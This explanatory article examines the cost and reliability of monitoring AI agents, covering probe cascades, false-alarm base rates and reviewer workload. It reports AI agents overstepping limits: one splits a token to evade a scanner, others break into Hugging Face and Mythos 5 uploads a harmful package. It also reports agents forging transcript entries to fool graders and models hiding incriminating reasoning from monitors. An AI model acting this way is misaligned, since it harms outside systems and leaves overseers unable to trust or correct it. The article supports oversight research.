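In the first cascade, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% to one that cost three times as much. In the formula above, setting c₂ to 1 makes c₁ a third and p × c₂ a tenth, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues give. Passing on fewer cases would have saved little, so they needed a cheaper first classifier.

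They found one in the guarded model itself. As a model processes text, it calculates lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results into a single score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Having a separate, much smaller model read the same token would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

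In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of it, close to the 5% in the invented company's cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra cost at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic".

The fall from 23.7% to 1% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. The same classifier is a smaller share of the cost when the model is more expensive. The table gives a cleaner comparison and still shows a fall of more than 96%. There is no sign that protection got worse. The apparent improvement in the last row is weak evidence that it got better, since it rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the cascade before it.

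It is less clear how far these savings carry over to agents. The classifiers look for one narrow kind of content, and Cunningham and colleagues cut the examples in their main probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, a tenth the length of the invented company's transcripts. An agent can do harm in many more ways, including fraud, leaks and deleted files. Adding a probe for each would cost very little, but every probe also sends some harmless sessions to the costly monitor. If ten probes each sent it 5% of sessions independently, it would have to read about 40% of all sessions. Monitoring would then cost about 10% of the agents' bill, even if the probes were free.

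### Who can use a probe, and how well it filters

A probe needs the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model, such as an AI developer or provider, can use one cheaply. The furniture maker rents its model and gets only text back.

An outsider can get around this by feeding the finished transcript to an open model and probing that model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests whether agents deceive people under pressure, replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe could tell falsified work from honest work in Gemini's transcripts. But replaying means paying for a second model to read everything, so the probe is no longer nearly free.

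The same test shows how much the filter's catch rate depends on its threshold. Researchers often rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. The probe's AUC for falsified work was 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified sessions with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with it set to flag 1%.

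If those rates applied to whole sessions, lowering the invented company's pass-on rate from 2% to 1% would save about $4,000 a day but lose two thirds of the detections. A company should therefore generally let its first filter pass on plenty and look for savings elsewhere. But the rates apply to single turns. With 50 turns per session and an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each, 64% of harmless sessions would trip the filter at least once. To avoid this, the company would have to set the threshold for whole sessions, or pass on only the suspicious turns with some context.

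Other work on probes is more encouraging about the amount of computing needed. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a cascade inside the probe, which does extra calculations only when its first answer is uncertain. On benchmarks with Gemma 3 27B, this was often as accurate as always doing the full calculation, with a fraction of the computing.

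Probes are also fast. *MCAIR* (2026), which looks for agents whose answers misrepresent what they did, needed less than 0.2 milliseconds to score a session once it had the activations. Calls to a language model judge took one to three seconds on average. Microsoft gives outside monitors one second to respond before it lets an action through, so many of those calls would finish too late.

### Giving the monitor less to read

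A company can also save money by showing the monitor only part of each transcript. In the MCAIR tests, GPT-4o-mini as judge used about 1,160 tokens per session when it was given only the final answer, 77% fewer than the 4,960 it used when given the whole record. But a monitor that reads only the answer would miss any harm that shows up only in the agent's steps.

Zhang and colleagues choose more carefully which parts a model reads. Their system checks actions before the agent takes them and uses fixed rules to select the ones a language model should examine. Some rules match a single action, such as a command that deletes files. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. A second model improves the rules by studying the harmful sessions they missed and the harmless ones they flagged.

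They tested this in two simulated multi-agent systems. In one, an outsider tried to talk an agent into revealing a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a database destroyed. The rules cut the tokens used for checking by 82% and 86%, and the system still caught every attack without a false alarm. But each test had only ten attacks and ten harmless runs, and most of the reduction came from the harmless runs, where the rules rarely triggered the auditor. Harmless work in a real office would often involve sensitive data and payments, so the rules would trigger it more often.

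Results were more mixed on OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks. Token use fell by 69%, from 47,800 to 14,600 per session, and false alarms fell from 11.8% to 5.9% of harmless runs. Detection also fell, from 81.5% to 72.8%. The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the cheaper system missed, and in five of them the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those five were clicks in a browser, which the benchmark recorded by number, so the rules couldn't distinguish one button from another. The rules also need tuning, since before tuning the system caught only 37% of harmful runs and still used 34,000 tokens.

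The auditor was a commercial model, and its provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a transcript because of the harmful material in it. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, so both detection rates include refusals. Of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned system caught, 14 were flagged only because of a refusal, and without these its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. A company that buys its monitor from a provider should decide in advance how to handle refusals, because if it treats them as failed requests, it may skip the transcripts it most needs to read.

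### A monitor that runs on a laptop

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, went further and trained a very small model to read transcripts by itself. It has about 14 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while even small language models usually have billions. They tested it on Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark of agents that cheat on command-line tasks by exploiting flaws in the checks on their work.

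The small model's headline AUC is 0.947, against 0.951 for GPT-5.4 as judge, but the two figures come from different sets of transcripts. On the same 442 transcripts, the small model scored 0.965 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.951. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the small model caught 91% of the cheating and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. A filter this cheap, used as the first stage of the invented company's cascade, would cut the total cost of monitoring from 2.5% to about 1.3% of the agents' bill, and nearly all of that 1.3% would pay for the second monitor.

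Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that their model costs about 10,000 times less per transcript than the judge, but they didn't measure this. They compare GPT-5.4's list price, about one cent per transcript, with the cost of the household electricity a laptop would use. The list price also covers hardware, staff and profit, so the real difference is probably smaller, though still large.

The bigger doubt is whether the filter would work outside the benchmark. It reads at most 4,096 tokens, about a fiftieth of one of the invented company's transcripts. It also depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, it caught only 8.5% of the cheating at the same threshold, and a version trained without it caught 23%. When another model rewrote the reasoning of 30 cheating runs in neutral language, the filter missed seven of them. The second monitor would never receive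 those seven, because in a cascade it reads only what the filter flags.

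## What can still be missed when everything is read?

Suppose the invented company records all of its million daily sessions and has a monitor read every one. A complete record is a generous assumption, since Anthropic learned of one unmonitored agent only because the agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is. But even with a complete record, if the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, most of its flags will be wrong.

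### A thousand false alarms a day

The monitor flags nine of the ten harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, although the monitor judges 99.9% of harmless sessions correctly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct from an unfinished transcript, calls it the base-rate fallacy to overlook this effect. With θ again for the true rate of harm, r for the share caught and f for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

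rθ ÷ (rθ + f(1−θ))

People have to check the flags, and at ten minutes each, 1,009 flags take about 168 hours, a day's work for 21 full-time reviewers. If the company has enough reviewers for only 100 flags a day and picks them at random, they will see 0.9 harmful sessions a day on average, about 900 times as many as they would see in 100 sessions drawn at random from the whole million. But the company is still sampling at the human review stage, even though it has paid to have 200 billion tokens read.

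| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Share of flags that are right | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | about 1,040 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | about 209 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 0.4 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, nearly half of the flags would be right, and one person could check them all in just over three hours. Tested monitors have much higher false-positive rates. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, the best detector was a language model that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its flags were right, but only because 8.1% of the test runs were rogue. At the invented company, the same monitor would raise 56,000 false flags a day, and about one flag in 5,900 would be right.

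A monitor that catches less can therefore be the better choice. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models spot made-up references in scientific papers, estimates that if 2% of references are fake, 24 out of 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fakes, but its flags were right more than twice as often. Suppose the invented company switched to a monitor that caught only six of the ten harmful sessions but raised only ten false flags. Reviewers with time for 100 flags a day would see all six harmful sessions, compared with 0.9 before.

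A company also can't rely on error rates from somebody else's test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a two-stage classifier decides whether to allow an action. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on ambiguous tasks, in which the classifier missed 81% of excessive actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. These results can both be correct because the tasks were different. The 17% is also imprecise, since with only 52 cases the true figure could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

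### Ten minutes for a ten-hour transcript

Ten minutes per flag is optimistic. A person can read about 2,500 words in that time, less than 2% of one of the company's transcripts, so the monitor has to point to the right passage. If reviewers read every flagged transcript in full, the company would need about 1,260 reviewers instead of 21.

Reviewers also get tired. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar "approval fatigue" among users who have to approve an agent's actions one by one and stop paying close attention. A reviewer at the invented company who has just dismissed 110 false flags may well dismiss the next one even if it is the fraud.

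Some flags also take expertise to judge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. A company can't get that expertise by hiring more people who are only quick at sorting alerts.

### Shortening the queue

Reviewers who can't read every flag can start with the most suspicious ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. For the same amount of human reviewing, simple detectors that score a transcript by its words found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model judge. The detectors' AUC (the chance of ranking a bad case above a good one) was 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.95 on the other.

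If scores at the invented company followed bell curves, a ranking with an AUC of 0.83 would put about half of the nine true flags in the top 100, and one with an AUC of 0.95 would put seven or eight there. In practice the ranking would probably do worse. The detectors in the study ranked ordinary transcripts, but a monitor has already flagged every session in the company's queue as suspicious, so the true flags are harder to tell from the false ones. If reviewers always stop after 100, they will never see a kind of harm that the ranking puts lower down. Reserving ten of the 100 places for random picks would give such cases a small chance of being read.

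A second monitor can also re-read the flagged sessions. There are only 1,009 of them, so even a model that costs ten times as much as the first would add only about 1% to the cost of full reading. If it forwarded 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, people would receive about eight true flags and ten false ones a day. But the two monitors together would miss 19% of harmful sessions, compared with 10% for the first alone.

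The 1% may also be too optimistic. Many false flags come from sessions that do look odd, such as a legitimate payment to a supplier that has just changed banks, and a second monitor may flag them too. If it forwarded 20% of the false flags, the company would still need more than four full-time reviewers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic filters its internal flags this way, and about 50 sessions a week reach its researchers. That number is manageable, but it doesn't show how many harmful sessions the filter discarded.

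### A map of the transcript

Software can also help reviewers navigate long transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some of the tool's scanners copy facts from the record, such as when the agent started a helper agent. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing at each step. The tool puts these facts and labels on one timeline, where a reviewer can click any label to see the passage it came from.

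In one test, an agent had to write a machine learning paper and used almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work it delegated to helper agents. Reading all of that would take one person about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. With a timeline of the work, a reviewer could quickly see that the agent began by sorting out permissions and tools, and that most of the tokens went to drafting and reviewing the manuscript. The labels marked only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

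That doesn't prove the agent formed hardly any hypotheses. Each output got only one main label, so the tool may have missed hypotheses that came up in passing, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that a missing label is weak evidence. The labelling model classified each output five times and gave the same answer every time for about 82% of them. Its labels are therefore fairly stable, but it could be making the same mistake five times. Someone would need to compare its labels with those of human experts to find out.

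The case study covers one run and doesn't test whether reviewers reach better or faster verdicts with the tool. Pilditch and colleagues see a danger of "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The links reduce this danger by letting the reviewer check a label against the source. They help much less when the model has labelled a theft as routine bookkeeping, because nothing on the timeline would prompt the reviewer to check.

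### Investigations without people

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for a system that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyber attacks through some of the company's products. Such investigations look for patterns across many users and interactions, so they could expose a theft spread over several sessions.

The company has already had to rely on machine reading to search about 141,000 transcripts. In July 2026 it reported that the search had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no others. There was a fourth incident, in transcripts that the first search had failed to collect.

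Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken 100 people more than seven years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that finds only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The people who designed this search also already knew what those four looked like.

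Automation has worked well for a related job. Anthropic reports that an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Success is easier to judge there than in an investigation, because an attack either gets through the filter or doesn't, while a transcript may not show whether a payment was authorised.

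Suppose an automated investigator handles all 1,009 of the invented company's flags and correctly dismisses the false ones, but also dismisses one true flag a day. Nobody will notice unless someone checks its decisions. If people re-examine 50 randomly chosen dismissals a day, they will find a wrong one about every 20 days. Sampling works quite well here because the monitor has already narrowed a million sessions down to a thousand.

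### A monitor with the agent's blind spot

Reading more sessions helps if a monitor's misses are random. Suppose a faulty instruction causes one harmful session a day, and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The fault has a 1% chance of going unnoticed for two days. But if the monitor always mistakes this kind of session for legitimate work, it will miss the fault every day, even if it reads every session.

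A second monitor from the same model family may not help. Developers tend to train related models on similar data and in similar ways, so the models may misjudge the same things. Yet a company often has good reasons to use its own models as monitors, such as not having to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Claude models monitor Claude's work inside Anthropic, and in the *Transect* case study Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the work of an agent that ran on the same model.

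One of Anthropic's four incidents shows how a monitor can repeat an agent's mistake. The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later tested whether its new offline monitors, which read transcripts after the fact, would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. They caught the other two but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

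This single case can't settle whether the monitor failed because it was related to the agent or because it believed what the agent wrote. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because the same model recognised the problem more often when it wasn't reading its own account of events. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 its tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

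A company could therefore run one monitor that sees only the agent's actions and their results. It shouldn't rely on that monitor alone, because an agent's reasoning often reveals misconduct. Without the reasoning, the small filter that Belenky and colleagues built missed most of the cheating. It makes sense to also run a monitor that sees the reasoning, although the two monitors' false alarms add up. Monitors with different jobs also help. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

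Finding out what a monitor misses is harder than counting its false alarms. Each day, the invented company's monitor misses one harmful session among the nearly one million it doesn't flag. If a team of 100 people read 80 of those transcripts a day between them, they would find a harmful one about every 34 years. The company can instead write its own harmful sessions, plant them and count how many the monitor catches, but this tests only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tested its models on an exercise that had signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within the rules, and its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

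### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Its value for monitoring depends on whether it reflects what drives the agent. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile," according to Gizmodo.

A little over a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had decreased from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so.

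OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That may well reflect a real improvement, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

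Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written words. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

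An agent's reasoning can also be readable and still be a poor guide to why it acted. Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the models said. To test the explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to uploading the package and edited the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

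So in those runs, the model's actions hardly changed even when what it wrote about its surroundings changed a great deal. The stated belief still mattered somewhat. When a message told the model outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it stopped pursuing the upload by that route in every run. These runs were restarts of one transcript with artificial edits, and Anthropic is less sure of this method than of reading the reasoning.

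A monitor should therefore give incriminating reasoning more weight than innocent reasoning. An agent's written plan to hide a payment is strong grounds for a flag, but its statement that the clerk approved the payment is very little evidence that the clerk did. In the tests for *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a model that reasons at length before answering had the highest rate of false claims of success on one benchmark, 79%, and it often argued in its reasoning that the task was done, without checking. The paper recommends comparing the transcript directly with the state of the outside world when the stakes are high. For the furniture maker, that means looking up the clerk's approval in the approval log and the payment in the bank statement, neither of which the agent can write to.

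## How much of their own agents' work do AI companies review?

The invented company knows how many of its sessions it records, how many a model reads and how many a person reads. Outsiders seldom get all three figures for a real AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI described parts of their internal monitoring during 2026, mostly in words rather than percentages. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, assessed four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the report's public summary doesn't give these percentages either.

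| Whose agents | Recorded | Read by a model | Read by people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, critical AI development | All of it, in central records | All of those records | Not stated | Planned for January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, internal work in 2026 | At least one agent went unmonitored | Claude models read sessions | About 50 flagged sessions a week | Company's figures, as told by the blog ai.rud.is |
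| OpenAI, a long-running model used by staff | Whole sessions | Whole sessions, as they unfold | Sessions that the monitor pauses | Self-reported, July 2026 |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation | Transcripts, with gaps | Not a focus before July 2026; the aim is now all work that involves tools | Alerts, by staff on call | Self-reported, August 2026 |
| Google and Meta | No details in METR's summary | No details | No details | Told to METR in private |

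### One system for staff and agents

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal, under which AI would analyse central records of what staff and agents do, is the broadest of these. Anthropic had published it by May 2026, with the same wording and target date. Its October 19 updates report progress on several other goals but not this one, so outsiders couldn't tell how far along it was about ten weeks before the target date.

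The goal commits Anthropic to less than its name suggests. Anthropic promises to be "moving toward" this state, which it could truthfully claim with half the work done. The goal also covers only "critical" activities, which the roadmap leaves undefined, so deciding that a project isn't critical removes it from the records. The records may also omit agents that nobody knows about.

Putting staff and agents in one system helps reviewers work out who was responsible for a harmful action. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up some training data, and the agent deletes the examples that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. The engineer may have wanted this, a thief may have taken over the engineer's account, or the agent may have done it unprompted. A reviewer needs both the engineer's messages and the agent's steps to find out which. Anthropic gives theft, sabotage and tampering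 with training as reasons for the goal, and either a person or a model could do any of these.

But false alarms are worse for people than for agents, because people have careers to lose. If an engineer runs 20 sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, she will face a false alarm about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. Most of these would be dismissed, but a colleague might have to read what she wrote first.

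Anthropic's public roadmap doesn't cover how long the company would keep records about its staff, who could search them, or whether a manager could use them in a performance review. The company may well have rules on this elsewhere. It gives all full-time employees an unredacted version, so they may know more about the plan than outsiders.

In February 2026, Anthropic also listed some experimental security projects it might start. These included a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, and software that learns how users and services normally behave and flags anything unusual. Anthropic instead chose a trial of extreme security practices and a method for verifying which model produced a given output. As part of the verification project, it now signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless glitch. Signing makes the records more trustworthy, but a signature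 only proves where a text came from, so someone still has to read the text to see whether it describes a theft.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes the one outside test of Anthropic's monitors. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a rogue AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models. The researcher planned the attacks in notes that no monitor read. A model has to do much of its planning in writing, where a monitor can see it, and METR believes a monitor with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the scheme almost immediately.

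This advantage doesn't extend to the employees whose messages Anthropic's system also covers, because a person can plan a theft without writing anything down. Full reading is therefore likely to work better on agents than on employees. It will work less well on agents if their written reasoning becomes less revealing, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

### A monitor that can pause the session

OpenAI's most detailed account of monitoring a model used by its own staff is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026. It describes how the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, and withdrew the model. OpenAI restored limited access, with a new monitor, some weeks before publishing the post.

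One incident shows why the old controls weren't enough. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it for using an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running. The scanner checked only one action at a time, so it never detected a complete token.

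The new monitor follows each session live, checking the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the employee who started it. That employee is the first human to review the work and decides whether to let it continue.

Showing the alert to the user is good for privacy, since the user has already seen much of what is in the transcript. It is also quick, because the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. But it's a weak check on a careless user, who may click "continue" out of habit, and no check on one who wanted the agent to break the rules. OpenAI's post doesn't mention whether anyone else sees the alert.

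OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gives no numbers, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way the second time.

The "low severity" label seems too mild for one of the missed cases. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down on that machine, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. In another case, it tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. If OpenAI graded these cases by the damage done, its ratings depended partly on luck.

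OpenAI also reported in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access. This statement covers staff use of this model. On the day it published the post, OpenAI was linking agents from a different part of the company to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### What METR learned at four companies

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared private information about how it used and monitored AI, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

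It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust, and that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This is only limited reassurance, because an investigation begins only after somebody has noticed something.

METR's progress report states that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool them. Neither this report nor the public summary of the risk assessment states how much of the agents' work the systems covered. A system could have caught many harmful acts by checking nearly all of the work, or by checking a small share in which harmful acts were common.

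The terms of the exercise also limited what outsiders could learn. Companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had taken part. METR tried not to invite obvious safety comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

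METR discloses all this and stands by its conclusions. The companies did not have the right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. The summary is decent evidence that monitoring at the four companies was imperfect in early 2026, but readers can't use it to rank them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during hacking exercises that were supposed to measure the agents' abilities in isolation. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.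 About 700 of them joined the attack.

In a technical report in August, OpenAI set out what it had noticed before and after the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to a hacking exercise and a message board; on-call staff advised that the exercise need not stop |
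| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed the exercises on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to the same store | Began stopping the exercises about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the exercises |

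The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI's report lists no alert from those days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. In an earlier statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems and begun containing the damage before the two security teams were in contact.

OpenAI used security tools to monitor its networks, servers and accounts, and three of the alerts in the table came from such tools. It also kept the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. But its monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on coding agents that staff used, rather than on research work such as these exercises. So OpenAI had recorded most of the evidence, and the monitor that might have checked it in time wasn't running on the exercises.

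OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the exercises because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. That's a good reason to turn off a filter, but it doesn't justify leaving the transcripts unread, since reading them doesn't change the test result.

### A sample would have been enough

Exhaustive monitoring wasn't necessary to discover the message board in July. If a model had read a random 1% of these agents' transcripts, the sample would have included about 12 of the 1,200 agents that used the board, and the chance of missing them all would have been less than one in 100,000. A 0.1% sample would have had a 70% chance of including at least one. The problem would also have been easy to recognise, because one agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

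Faster detection would have required reading more sessions. Over 50 agents found the main board within hours of its first message on July 8. A 1% sample of live sessions would have had about a 39% chance of including at least one of those 50, and a 10% sample over 99%. A single agent left the first note during a training run on May 12, and a 1% sample would have had only a 1% chance of including it. Reading every session would have helped most then, about two months before the attack.

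OpenAI's staff had seen the message board by May 26, and responders found it again on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to spot warning signs and to act on them. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp in early July that the board existed or why it mattered. A monitor that read every transcript would have sent more warnings, but OpenAI had not acted on the ones it had.

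### Gaps in the record

Transcripts can be incomplete even when a company tries to keep all of them. METR received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them. It estimates that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity by message volume, but that most transcripts were missing a small part, which left METR with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. One cause of the gaps was that the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped recent entries.

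Some entries were also false. Agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, and each forgery's preparations were visible earlier in the transcript. A monitor could therefore detect the forgery by reading the whole session, but might accept the forged result if it checked only the latest steps.

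OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's 96 transcripts. The two may concern different runs, since OpenAI was describing what it found when it examined the models' training. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

### How the investigators read 1,300 transcripts

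Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do nearly all the reading and inspected a small number of passages themselves. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the transcripts, about $300 for each. The invented company pays $0.405 per transcript, but its transcripts are much shorter and its monitor reads each of them once, to answer one question.

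The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a graph. Their accounts were also too charitable to the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

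The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. Anthropic's offline monitor made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos 5, taking on the agent's account of events. Because this happened with two companies' models, the problem more plausibly lies in how models read transcripts than in a quirk of one product.

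OpenAI set the period METR investigated, could redact anything that wasn't public, and limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, no redaction affected its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the account of what OpenAI monitored, and what it noticed when, comes from OpenAI.

### Every workload with tools

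After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring all work in which a model has access to tools. Its August report describes this as under way. The company has extended its monitoring of reasoning to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models, alongside internal coding. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. OpenAI also said it was using significantly more computing power for this. The report gives no target date for full coverage and no figure for the percentage of work currently monitored.

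A model without tools can't send an email or delete a file, so not monitoring it is a sensible way to save money. Knowing about every workload that has tools is harder. OpenAI is building software to find and stop evaluations anywhere in the company by type of work, agent or task, which suggests that doing so wasn't easy in July.

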